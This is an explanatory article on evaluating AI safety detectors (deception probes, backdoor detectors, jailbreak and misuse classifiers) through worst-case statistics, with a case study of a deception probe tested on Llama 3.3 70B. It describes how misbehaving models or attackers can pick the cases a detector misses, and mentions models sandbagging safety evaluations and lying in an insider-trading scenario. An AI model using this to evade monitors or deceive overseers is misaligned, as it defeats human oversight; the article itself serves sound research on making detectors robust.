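# Choosing the least favorable alternative when evaluating AI safety detectors

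## What a detector's error rates assume about the models it must catch

In AI safety, a detector is a program that examines an AI model, or its input and output text, and flags signs of misbehavior or misuse. Some detectors look for lies, some for hidden behavior that an attacker has planted in the model, and others for users seeking help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Developers test a detector on cases already known to be good or bad and count its mistakes. These error rates hold for the tested cases and others sufficiently like them. A detector that catches nearly every bad case in one collection may miss most of those in another.

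In statistics, an alternative is a kind of case that a test should catch. The least favorable alternative is the one in a given set that the test catches least often. For an AI detector, this is the lie, backdoor or attack it is most likely to miss. The detection rate for that case can be far below the average that an evaluation reports.

### Four kinds of detector

A deception probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to train one. Researchers give the model the same factual statement twice, presented as the model's own writing, once with an instruction to pretend to be honest and once with an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They then train the probe to tell from the activations which instruction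 the model was given. The probe gives new text a score, and researchers treat a high score as a sign of deception.

Researchers disagree about what a deception probe should flag. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want to catch strategic deception, which is an attempt to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, settle for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes are false. Only the Smith definition covers a model that misleads its user with carefully chosen truths, and only the Hollinsworth definition covers one that knowingly states a falsehood without intending to deceive.

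A backdoor detector takes in a whole model and classifies it as backdoored or clean. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, sets it off. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research program TrojAI, describes two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters without running the model on any input. Trigger inversion works backward to look for an input that would set off the hidden behavior.

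A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets around a model's safeguards to extract harmful information, and a jailbreak classifier guards against this while the model is in use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It reads the prompt and the reply together, because a reply full of riddles or code words can look harmless without the request. The classifier flags exchanges with harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

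A misuse filter looks for dangerous requests, disguised or not. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. It reads the activations of Gemini, Google's language model, as the model processes a prompt, and flags prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. People who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers, so a filter strict enough to stop the attackers tends to stop some defenders too.

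### What the error rates measure

The null class is the set of benign models or inputs that a detector should not flag, such as honest answers for a deception probe, clean models for a backdoor detector, or ordinary conversations for a jailbreak classifier or misuse filter. An alternative is one kind of misbehaving model or harmful input that it should flag. The assumed class is the set of all alternatives that a claim about the detector covers. The people making the claim sometimes list these alternatives, but readers often have to infer them from the test set.

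Most detectors produce a score. The operator picks a threshold and treats every case above it as flagged. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it wrongly flags. For a score s and a threshold t:

true positive rate = P(s > t, given a bad case)

false positive rate = P(s > t, given a benign case)

Lowering the threshold t never reduces the true positive rate or the false positive rate. A detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%, so that rate means little without the false positive rate.

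The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves) equals the probability that a random bad case scores above a random benign one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC covers every threshold, it can be high for a detector that is useless at the threshold an operator needs. For example, if 90% of bad cases score above every benign case and the other 10% score below them all, the AUROC is 0.9 and the detector can catch 90% of bad cases with no false alarms. If instead 10% of benign cases score above every bad case and the rest score below them all, the AUROC is also 0.9, but the detector catches nothing at a false positive rate of 1%.

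Balanced accuracy avoids that problem by fixing the threshold. It is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which is the share of benign cases the detector does not flag. A detector that never flags anything scores 0.5. One that catches 30% of bad cases at a false positive rate of 1% scores (0.30 + 0.99)/2, or about 0.65.

### The two blanks in "96% at 1%"

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) quotes a figure like "catches 96% at 1% false positives" for an influential deception probe, and revises it downward after finding a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Even if the code had been flawless, the claim would be incomplete without specifying which benign cases the 1% refers to and which bad cases the 96% refers to.

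A detector's false positive rate depends on the null class used to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their early classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and later measured how often the finished system flagged Anthropic's production traffic. A detector can have different false positive rates on these two null classes. A threshold that flags 1% of everyday chat might flag 15% of the questions that security engineers ask. Backdoor detectors have a similar problem, because a badly trained clean model also makes strange, consistent errors. Reese and colleagues report that such models were a major source of false positives throughout TrojAI.

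The second blank is for the assumed class, and medicine offers the best-documented parallel. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how a test's accuracy varies with the people who take it. In their hypothetical example, a doctor reads two reports on a test for bacterial infection. In the first, which compares 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from the orthopedic clinic, the test catches 97% of infections and clears 97% of the uninfected. In the second, which covers the general population, it catches 72% and clears 92%. If one in ten of the doctor's own patients has an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first report's figures and 50% by the second's.

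Medical tests err most often on people close to the line between sick and well. A study that draws its patients from one clinic and its healthy controls from another includes few such people, so it can understate the test's error rates. The same can happen with a lie detector if its makers compare models under explicit orders to lie with models answering trivia honestly, because this leaves out the hard cases among both lying and honest models.

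### One alternative or many

A hypothesis is simple if it specifies a single probability distribution for the data, and composite if it covers a family of distributions. The problem is easiest when the null and the alternative are both simple. Statistical theory then gives a best detector, meaning that no other rule with the same false positive rate catches more. This detector computes how probable the observation is under each hypothesis and flags the case when the ratio of alternative to null exceeds a threshold.

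Song, Dulek and Gezici (2025) explain in *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework* that, with a composite alternative, a single rule is best against every member only under special conditions. They give the example of a normally distributed measurement with variance 1, whose mean is 0 when all is well and some other number, positive or negative, when something is wrong. A rule that flags measurements above 1.645 has a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 64% of bad cases if the true mean is 2, but only about one in ten thousand if the true mean is −2. A rule that flags anything beyond 1.96 in either direction also has a false positive rate of 5%, and it catches 52% in both situations. Each rule beats the other for some means, so the choice between them depends on which departures from zero one expects or fears.

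AI detectors nearly always face composite alternatives, meaning that the class they must catch contains several different behaviors. For deception alone, Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose developers fine-tuned it to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, a model playing a deceitful character in a story, and a model that underperforms on an evaluation because it reasons that a low score will get it deployed. They suspect that the first is a conditioned reflex, doubt that the second involves any intent to deceive, and regard the third as the real target. These behaviors may have little in common inside the network, so a detector's success on one is weak evidence that it will catch another. The null class is usually composite too. Kramár and colleagues, for example, list four kinds of benign input alongside five kinds of attack.

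### Averages, minimums and model organisms

Average-case evaluation scores a detector by its mean performance over the alternatives. If the detector catches alternative i at rate TPRᵢ, and that alternative has weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to 1, the score is the sum of wᵢ × TPRᵢ. The weights should reflect how often each alternative will occur in use. Few people know these frequencies for AI misbehavior, and in practice the weights often depend on how many examples of each alternative happen to be in the test set. If it holds 500 transcripts of one kind of lie and 50 of another, the first kind counts ten times as much in the pooled true positive rate. Pooling has the same effect on an AUROC, which becomes a weighted mean of the AUROCs for the separate alternatives against the shared null class. Such a mean can be well above the lowest AUROC it includes. A baseline probe that Natarajan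 and colleagues ran on ten deception datasets had a mean AUROC of 0.689 and a minimum of 0.374.

Minimax evaluation drops the weights and judges the detector by its lowest TPRᵢ. The name comes from the wider theory, in which a designer minimizes the maximum loss. In *Minimax Robust Detection*, Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) think the common complaint that this approach is too pessimistic is sometimes fair, and that much depends on how the class is defined. Good performance on the worst member of too small a class doesn't guarantee good performance on models outside it, while in too large a class the worst case can hide how the detector performs on all the other members. In the extreme case where the class includes a model that produces exactly the same data as a benign one, every detector flags that model at its false positive rate, so the worst-case score can't be used to distinguish a good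 detector from random guessing.

As a compromise, Song and colleagues describe a restricted rule that maximizes the average detection rate while keeping the minimum above a chosen floor. This rule uses whatever rough knowledge of the weights one has and limits the damage if that knowledge is wrong.

Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in a known way so that they can test detectors on them. Researchers use them because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, nobody has examples of the highly capable misaligned models that matter most. Training organisms is a way of sampling alternatives, although people often describe it as a further method of evaluation. The evaluator must still choose how to score the sample, for example by reporting either the mean detection rate across a dozen organisms or the lowest one.

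The lowest detection rate in the class of models can also be lower than the lowest rate among a dozen organisms drawn from it. The sample may add to this gap by favoring liars that are easier to detect. Cooney and colleagues argue that to label an organism a liar, researchers must first show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build organisms whose lies are detectable in at least some setting. A liar whose beliefs left no readable trace would be a natural candidate for the least favorable alternative, but researchers could not label it reliably enough to include it in the test.

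### Two detectors, two rankings

The choice of summary matters a great deal. Suppose, for example, that detectors A and B have the same false positive rate and that the assumed class contains two types of misbehavior, with type 1 making up 80% of cases.

| Detector | Catches type 1 | Catches type 2 | Average (80% type 1) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.4 |

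Detector A catches 780 of 1,000 bad cases, compared with 480 for detector B, but B performs better in the worst case. The least favorable alternative is type 2 for A and type 1 for B, so identifying the hardest case requires specifying the detector.

The ranking of the detectors by average catch rate depends on the 80% figure. The two tie at 0.6 when the types are equally common, and B does better when type 2 is in the majority. The even split is the least favorable distribution, the mixture for which the better detector's catch rate is lowest. An operator who chooses a detector at random for each case, with a 40% chance of using A and a 60% chance of using B, catches 0.6 of either type, which is better than the worst case of A or B alone.

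The ranking also depends on treating all misses as equally serious. Per 100 bad cases, A misses 8 of type 1 and 14 of type 2, while B misses 48 and 4. If a missed type 2 case does more than four times the harm of a missed type 1 case, B has the lower expected harm even with type 1 at 80%. So a concern about rare disasters does not by itself require minimax evaluation, since an average that weights misses by their actual harm can account for it. The case for using the minimum is strongest where nobody can defend particular weights or where an adversary sets them. An attacker who learns that A is in use will switch to type 2, and the mixture behind A's 0.78 average will no longer occur.

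### Three questions about any evaluation

If the people who built a detector also chose the class of models it is tested on, neither the detector nor the test will cover kinds of misbehavior they didn't think of. TrojAI separated these roles by having evaluators build the models and withhold the test set from the teams writing detectors. Cunningham and colleagues went further and let human attackers devise the harmful inputs.

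For some classes of alternatives, a statistician can calculate the worst member, the one the detector is least likely to catch, as Peter Huber did in 1965 for data contaminated by outliers. More often, evaluators test the detector on a list of alternatives and take the lowest detection rate, or they use a red team, people or programs that try to produce cases the detector misses. Either method gives an upper bound on the worst-case detection rate, and how close that bound is to the true rate depends on the length of the list or the skill and persistence of the attackers.

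A detector's error rates also depend on whether the misbehaving party can respond to the detector. An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, has a relevant story. Bob wants to find a French speaker, so he asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first person who manages it does speak French. Then he puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to whoever can say "I want a million pounds" in French on the next street corner. A passer-by who speaks no French asks ChatGPT for the translation and collects the money. A developer who runs a detector on a fixed set of transcripts is in Bob's position before he put up the poster. The developer is in Bob's later position if users can rephrase a blocked prompt and try again or, in effect, if training rewards the model for passing the detector.

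## Huber's test for contaminated data, where the worst case can be calculated

The simplest detection problem has one kind of benign case to pass and one kind of bad case to catch, so there is no need to search for the worst case. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson found the best test for this problem in 1933. In 1965 Peter Huber let both kinds of case vary within a stated limit. He could still work out exactly which variants are hardest to tell apart and which test does best against them. His result depends on a strong assumption about how far the cases can vary.

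### The best test between two known distributions

Suppose a probe scores each of a model's replies. An honest model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a lying model's scores follow one with mean 1 and variance 1. Call these distributions P₀ and P₁, and their densities p₀(x) and p₁(x). The likelihood ratio of a score x is

L(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x),

which for these two distributions equals exp(x − 0.5). A score of 0.5 is equally likely from either model, and higher scores favor lying.

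By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no rule with a false positive rate of at most α has a higher true positive rate than the rule that flags a case when L(x) exceeds a threshold t, with t set so that the false positive rate is exactly α. Flagging a score of x adds p₀(x) to the false positive rate and p₁(x) to the true positive rate, so L(x) is the gain in true positive rate per unit of false positive rate. Flagging the scores with the highest L(x) therefore gives the highest true positive rate that α allows. If many cases sit exactly at the threshold, the designer may need to flag a random share of them to bring the false positive rate up to α.

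With several independent scores, the likelihood ratio of the whole set is the product of the separate ratios. Fauß and colleagues point out that the same ratio, with a different threshold, is also best for minimizing a weighted sum of the two error rates or the overall probability of error. In the example, a test based on ten replies with t set to 1 flags the model when its average score exceeds 0.5. It wrongly flags about 6% of honest models and misses about 6% of lying ones.

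### When a tenth of the scores can be anything

Suppose an honest model gets nine scores of 0 and, because of a glitch, one score of 10. The nine scores of 0 give a combined likelihood ratio of about 90 to 1 in favor of honesty, but the score of 10 favors lying by about 13,000 to 1, so all ten together favor lying by 148 to 1. Huber (1965) argued in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* that a few bad observations should never override the evidence of the majority, and looked for a test that prevents this.

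He assumed that the designer knows P₀ and P₁, but that the data come from contaminated versions of them:

Q₀ = (1 − ε)P₀ + εH₀

Q₁ = (1 − ε)P₁ + εH₁

Here ε is a known fraction, and H₀ and H₁ can be any distributions. The null class contains every possible Q₀, and the assumed class contains every possible Q₁. We can imagine an adversary who picks H₀ and H₁ to make the test fail.

The ordinary likelihood ratio test performs badly against this adversary. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the adversary gives contaminated replies under H₀ enormous scores. One such score among ten replies is enough to flag an honest model, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Including the errors the test makes on uncontaminated replies brings the false positive rate to 67%. The adversary can raise the miss rate to the same level with enormous negative scores under H₁.

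### Why the hardest pair is the most similar pair

Statisticians had used least favorable distributions before Huber. Reinhardt (1961), in *The Use of Least Favorable Distributions in Testing Composite Hypotheses*, credits the idea to Neyman and Pearson, Abraham Wald, Erich Lehmann and Charles Stein. Reinhardt describes a problem where only the null is composite. The usual method was to guess a mixture of the null distributions that resembles the alternative, then use the Neyman-Pearson lemma to test one against the other. In Huber's problem both hypotheses are composite, so the task is to find a least favorable pair, with one distribution from each.

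For any fixed pair Q₀ and Q₁, the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the best test. On a single score, the smallest possible sum of the two error rates equals the overlap of the two densities, the area under both curves. An adversary who wants even the best test to do badly therefore tries to maximize this overlap.

The adversary cannot change the portions (1 − ε)p₀ and (1 − ε)p₁, but can add probability ε to each side. Adding to the honest side creates new overlap only at scores where the lying density is higher, so the adversary places H₀ among the high scores. For the same reason, it places H₁ among the low ones. To make the pair as similar as possible, the adversary starts with the scores where the likelihood ratio is largest and raises q₀, the density of Q₀, until the ratio there falls to a ceiling c″. Adding more probability lowers the ceiling, and the adversary stops when it has used all of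 ε. Similarly, raising q₁ at the low scores lifts the smallest ratios to a floor c′. Between the floor and the ceiling, the adversary adds nothing and the ratio is unchanged.

The likelihood ratio of the resulting pair is therefore a clipped version of the original:

q₁(x)/q₀(x) = c″ where L(x) ≥ c″

q₁(x)/q₀(x) = L(x) where c′ < L(x) < c″

q₁(x)/q₀(x) = c′ where L(x) ≤ c′

The best test between these two distributions multiplies the clipped ratios and compares the product with a threshold. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, write out the condition that fixes the ceiling, which is that q₀ must have total probability 1:

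(1 − ε) × (P₀[L < c″] + P₁[L ≥ c″]/c″) = 1

A matching equation determines the floor, c′. With normal scores and ε = 0.1, c″ is about 1.87 and c′ is about 0.54, so the test counts any score above 1.12 as 1.12 and any score below −0.12 as −0.12. It now classifies the honest model with nine scores of 0 and one of 10 as honest, by about 48 to 1.

The protection raises error rates only slightly when the scores are clean. The table gives approximate error rates for ten replies with the threshold at 1. By symmetry, each figure is both the false positive rate and the miss rate.

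| Test | Clean scores | Worst contamination, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood ratio | 6% | 67% |
| Clipped likelihood ratio | 7% | 20% |

Other ways of placing H₀ give the same overlap on a single score, but raising the honest density to a level ceiling yields the worst pair for every threshold and every number of scores at once. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2026) sets out the equivalence behind this, which is that a pair is least favorable at every threshold exactly when it minimizes every f-divergence with a smooth defining function. The f-divergences are a large family of measures of how much two distributions differ, so the least favorable pair is the most similar one by all of these measures at once.

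### The saddle point

Let C(test; pair) be the cost of using a test when the data come from a given pair of distributions, for example the sum of the error rates. Write δ* for the clipped test and (Q₀*, Q₁*) for the least favorable pair. Then for every other test δ and every other pair in the two classes,

C(δ*; Q₀, Q₁) ≤ C(δ*; Q₀*, Q₁*) ≤ C(δ; Q₀*, Q₁*)

The left-hand inequality means that no contamination the adversary could choose damages the clipped test more than the least favorable pair does. The right-hand inequality means that no other test does better against that pair. The point is called a saddle because it is a maximum over the adversary's choices and a minimum over the designer's.

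In the example, the middle term corresponds to error rates of about 20%. If ε is at most 0.1, an operator with ten replies can rely on error rates no higher than that, and no other test can guarantee that both will be lower. An evaluator who tries a detector on a list of alternatives doesn't learn its worst-case error rates or whether another test could guarantee lower ones.

The two inequalities also require different things of the adversary. Against the clipped test, outliers of 1.2 and outliers of 10 do the same harm, because the test counts both as 1.12. But if the adversary always used 10, a designer could throw out all scores near 10 and do much better than 20%. The least favorable outliers can't be thrown out this way, because they fall in the range of ordinary data and look as if they came from the opposite hypothesis.

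Fauß and colleagues note that the result also holds when the scores are not independent, provided that each one's distribution, given the others, stays within the class. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, consider an adversary who sees the whole dataset before deciding what to corrupt. This adversary increases the number of observations the designer needs by little more than a very slight increase in ε would.

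Huber did not say how to set the thresholds of his sequential test to achieve a required false positive rate. Saha and Ramdas solve this problem with a running measure of evidence. If an operator flags a model when that measure passes 1/α, which is 100 for a 1% false positive rate, the false positive rate stays at or below α, even if the operator checks after every reply and stops at any point.

### Which other classes have a calculable worst case

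Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, worked out what the contamination class has that makes the calculation possible. For any event A, such as a score above 2, take the highest probability that A has under any member of the class. Buja, in a later paper on the theorem, calls this the upper probability, w(A). Under contamination it is (1 − ε)P(A) + ε, because the adversary can put all the outliers inside A. Huber and Strassen's condition is that any two events satisfy

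w(A or B) + w(A and B) ≤ w(A) + w(B)

Upper probabilities that satisfy this condition are called 2-alternating capacities. The contamination class qualifies because the adversary has a single budget of outliers, and each outlier can be a high score or a low one, but not both.

When the condition holds, a single member of the class is the worst case for every event in a nested series, such as scores above 1, above 2 and above 3. Lowering a threshold produces such a series. The adversary therefore has no reason to switch distributions when the threshold moves, and the minimax test is an ordinary Neyman-Pearson test between one fixed pair of distributions. Huber and Strassen also proved that the condition is, in a certain sense, necessary. All the neighborhoods statisticians customarily used in 1973 satisfied it.

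Researchers now often define the class of possible distributions as all those within a set Kullback-Leibler divergence of a reference distribution. This suits problems where all the data deviate slightly from the reference and none deviate greatly. Fauß and colleagues explain that the worst distributions in this class change with the threshold and the number of observations. Gül (2026), in *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test*, adds that when no deterministic minimax test exists, a randomized one may, though its guarantee usually holds only for a single observation.

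When a detector must choose among three or more hypotheses, there is generally no single set of distributions that is worst for every kind of confusion, even under contamination. Making two distributions more alike can make a third easier to distinguish from them. Huber's solution therefore can't be applied directly to sorting models into honest, mistaken and lying.

### The breakdown point

As ε grows, the two least favorable distributions become more alike, until at some value of ε they coincide. That value depends on the total variation distance (TV) between P₀ and P₁, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

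Suppose that some distribution Q belongs to both classes. Its density must be at least (1 − ε)p₀(x) and at least (1 − ε)p₁(x) at every x, so it must be at least (1 − ε) times the larger of p₀(x) and p₁(x). The area under the larger of the two densities is 1 + TV, while the area under the density of Q is 1. Such a Q therefore exists exactly when (1 − ε)(1 + TV) ≤ 1, which rearranges to

ε ≥ TV/(1 + TV)

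*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) uses the same limit in the form TV ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

The event whose probability differs most between honest and lying models is a score above 0.5. Its probability is 0.69 for a lying model and 0.31 for an honest one, so TV is 0.38 and the two classes begin to overlap when ε is about 0.28. At that level of contamination or higher, an honest model and a lying one can produce scores with the same distribution, so no test's worst-case true positive rate can exceed its worst-case false positive rate, even if more replies are collected.

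Fauß and colleagues stress that the breakdown point depends on the hypotheses and not on the test. A better probe can therefore raise it, but a better rule for combining the scores cannot. If the two means were 3 apart instead of 1, the breakdown point would rise to 0.46, and it approaches one half as the distributions separate completely. The breakdown point also depends on the kind of contamination. Saha and Ramdas use a larger class, which contains every distribution within a total variation distance ε of P₀ or P₁. In this class the adversary can also choose where to remove probability, and the breakdown point is TV/2, or 0.19 in the example.

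An operator who stays below the breakdown point still has to know ε rather accurately. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct a pair of distributions, with only three possible outcomes, for which a test designed for one value of ε fails when the true value is slightly higher. The sum of its two error rates tends to 1 as the data accumulate, as with a coin toss. Overestimating ε is safer, but a tiny increase can multiply the number of observations needed. These are worst cases, and contamination changes the required sample size by no more than a constant factor if ε is small enough compared with the squared Hellinger distance between P₀ and P₁, another measure of how far apart they are.

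### A fraction of bad cases

In the ten-reply example, only some of the evidence about each model is contaminated, and the rest can outweigh it. Published error rates for detectors usually count whole cases, with one decision per transcript, prompt or model. If a fraction ε of the bad cases is arbitrary, there is no clean evidence about those cases to outweigh the contamination.

Take a detector that catches 96% of the kind of bad case it was tested on, and suppose that a fraction ε of the bad cases in use are of some other kind. Its true positive rate is

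(1 − ε) × 0.96 + ε × (catch rate on the other kind)

The last term can't be negative, and it is zero if the detector never flags the other kind. The guaranteed rate is therefore (1 − ε) × 0.96, which is 0.864 at ε = 0.1. The false positive rate, measured on the null class, is more sensitive to contamination. If a tenth of benign cases are arbitrary, a false positive rate of 1% can rise to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1, or 10.9%. If only 1% of benign cases are arbitrary, it can still nearly double, from 1% to 1.99%.

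At ε = 1, an adversary chooses every bad case freely, so the guaranteed true positive rate is zero for any detector that leaves at least one possible case unflagged. The guarantee therefore depends more on ε than on the measured rate of 0.96, and a test set gives no information about ε. A developer could claim a guaranteed rate of 0.864 by assuming that nine in ten lies will resemble the tested ones, but that assumption fails for a model that chooses its lies to evade the detector. Any guarantee against such a model requires restricting its choices, as in the backdoor games where the attacker must accept a random trigger.

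### Who moves first

An adversary's power also depends on what it knows when it chooses. In a small example of this, detector A catches 90% of type 1 cases and 30% of type 2 cases, while detector B catches 40% of type 1 and 80% of type 2.

If the attacker picks the type after learning which detector is in use, the operator's best choice is B, which guarantees a detection rate of 0.4. If the type is settled first and the operator knows it, the operator can use A against type 1 and B against type 2, for a detection rate of at least 0.8. The detectors are the same in both situations, so the difference comes entirely from who chooses second. An evaluator who reports the best detector for each kind of misbehavior is in effect reporting 0.8, but an operator whose detector is public should plan on 0.4.

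An operator who chooses at random, using A 40% of the time and B otherwise, catches 0.6 of either type. The operator can't guarantee more than 0.6, because an attacker who splits evenly between the types holds A to (0.9 + 0.3)/2 and B to (0.4 + 0.8)/2, which are both 0.6. The 40% mixture and the even split form a saddle point, as do Huber's clipped test and least favorable pair.

The 0.6 holds only if the attacker does not know which detector will handle a particular case, though it may know the 40%. If the attacker finds out each time, it sends type 2 to A and type 1 to B, and the operator catches only 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is less than the 0.4 it would be sure of catching by always using B.

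Randomization can matter within a single robust test too. Fauß and colleagues describe one that ignores all weak evidence by setting the likelihood ratio to exactly 1 over a range of middling observations. Many cases then tie at 1. If the threshold is also 1 and the test uses a single observation, the false positive rate is about 12.5% when the operator flags none of the ties and about 50.7% when the operator flags them all. To get a rate in between, the operator has to flag a random share of the ties.

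### How much pessimism to buy

In Huber's setting, we can check the complaint that minimax tests are too pessimistic by calculating how much performance they lose under ordinary conditions. On clean scores, the clipped test for ε = 0.1 needs roughly 12% more replies than the ordinary test to reach the same error rates, and the one for ε = 0.25 needs roughly 40% more. The ε = 0.25 test has clip points of about 1.08 and 0.93, so it uses little more than whether each score is above or below 0.5. Fauß and colleagues call this over-robustification, meaning that the designer has allowed for so much contamination that the test works poorly under ordinary conditions.

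Their reply to the complaint is mostly about choosing the size of the class carefully. Assuming unlimited outliers is too pessimistic when gross errors are easy to spot, for example when a measurement has a known range. A designer can then cap the outlier density, and the resulting test may dampen strong evidence instead of clipping it. The contamination class can also be too optimistic, because it requires the remaining 1 − ε of the data to follow the model exactly.

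Fauß and colleagues also argue that worst cases need not be far-fetched. A defective sensor that hovers around a slightly wrong value could produce their least favorable outliers. A minimax test is meant to perform acceptably throughout the class. They compare it to a smoke detector, whose sensitivity in the laboratory is irrelevant if it has to work for years in a dusty basement. They agree that adapting to an estimate of what the data look like is usually better when an operator can make that estimate quickly and reliably.

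This defense works less well for AI detectors. An engineer can often say how a sensor drifts and set the size of the class accordingly, but nobody has comparable grounds for deciding how far a future model's lies may differ from those in a test set. An evaluator can still use the minimax calculation, but only to show how the guarantee changes with the assumed size of the class.

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, had already proposed the kind of compromise that Song and colleagues describe, the best average subject to a floor on the worst case. They set the floor by taking the best achievable worst case and deciding how much of it to give up. For detectors A and B, with a guess that 80% of bad cases are type 1, the options look like this:

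| Chance of using A | Catches type 1 | Catches type 2 | Average (80% type 1) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.4 |

An operator who insists on a worst case of at least 0.5 can use A up to 60% of the time, for an average of 0.66. Compared with the minimax rule, this lowers guaranteed detection by 0.10 and raises expected detection by 0.06. If the guess is backwards and 80% of cases are type 2, the compromise still catches 0.54 of all cases, while A alone catches 0.42.

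## A deception probe tested on models told to lie

Huber could describe every distribution his test might be applied to, but researchers testing a deception probe have only the lies they can get a model to tell, and the easiest way to get one is to ask for it. In February 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI systems, published *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. The "96% at 1%" figure comes from their probe. Other researchers have since run it on different lies and compared those lies with different honest text, and its scores range from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

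### How the probe works

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the probe for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They paired each training statement once with the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once with the same instruction but "deceptive" in place of "honest". Natarajan and colleagues explain that the training data leave out the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each statement. For example, the probe gets the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the ending that makes the statement true or false, so it can only learn from what the instruction changed inside the model.

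At each remaining token, the activations at one layer of the network form a vector h. Logistic regression finds weights w and a constant b that make the token score

s(h) = w·h + b

high after the deceptive instruction and low after the honest one. To score a new reply of n tokens, the probe averages the token scores:

S = (s(h₁) + … + s(hₙ))/n

Because S is an average, it can miss one deceptive sentence in a long, otherwise honest passage. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression worked better than two other linear methods.

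They set the threshold on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, aiming to flag 1% of the model's replies. Then they tested the probe on lies unlike the training statements. In the insider trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie. In the sandbagging scenario, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. Another set, Roleplaying, has short stories in which a character has a reason to deceive someone.

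The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging, and the researchers reported a true positive rate of at least 96% at the 1% threshold. The insider trading score is an average over many replies by Llama 3.3 70B to one scripted situation, so it supports a claim about how that model lies in that situation.

### Counting tokens instead of replies

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method called for averaging the token scores within each Alpaca reply and setting the threshold so that 1% of replies scored above it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens scored above it. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, only the threshold changed, but the true positive rate on Roleplaying fell from 96% to 73.2%.

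The threshold based on single tokens was too low, so the probe had been flagging more than 1% of ordinary replies. This is surprising because averages vary less than the numbers that go into them, so such a threshold would usually be too high for whole replies and would catch too few lies. Differences in length could explain the result. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 benign replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring below 1, while the other 30 have five tokens each, all scoring above 2. The short replies contain less than 0.1% of the tokens, so the pooled threshold falls below 1 and the probe flags all 30, or 3% of replies. To flag only 1% of replies, the threshold would have to be above 2.

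The correction doesn't affect the AUROC. Cooney and colleagues add that the original researchers had warned that thresholds were unstable, with small changes such as the choice of layer causing large swings in the detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, has a more extreme case. A probe for falsified reports has an AUROC of 0.979. It catches 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allows false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit is 1%.

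### Honest answers after a dishonest prompt

Alpaca is also an easy null class because most of its replies have nothing to do with deception. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes of this type often flagged fiction and harmless role-play.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, keeping the lies fixed and changing only the honest answers. They gave Llama 3.3 70B fifteen personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania. They asked each persona about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts, and used the false answers as the lies. For the honest answers, they asked the same questions under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The Goldowsky-Dill probe distinguished the lies from the honest answers with an average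 AUROC of 0.862, weighting each persona equally.

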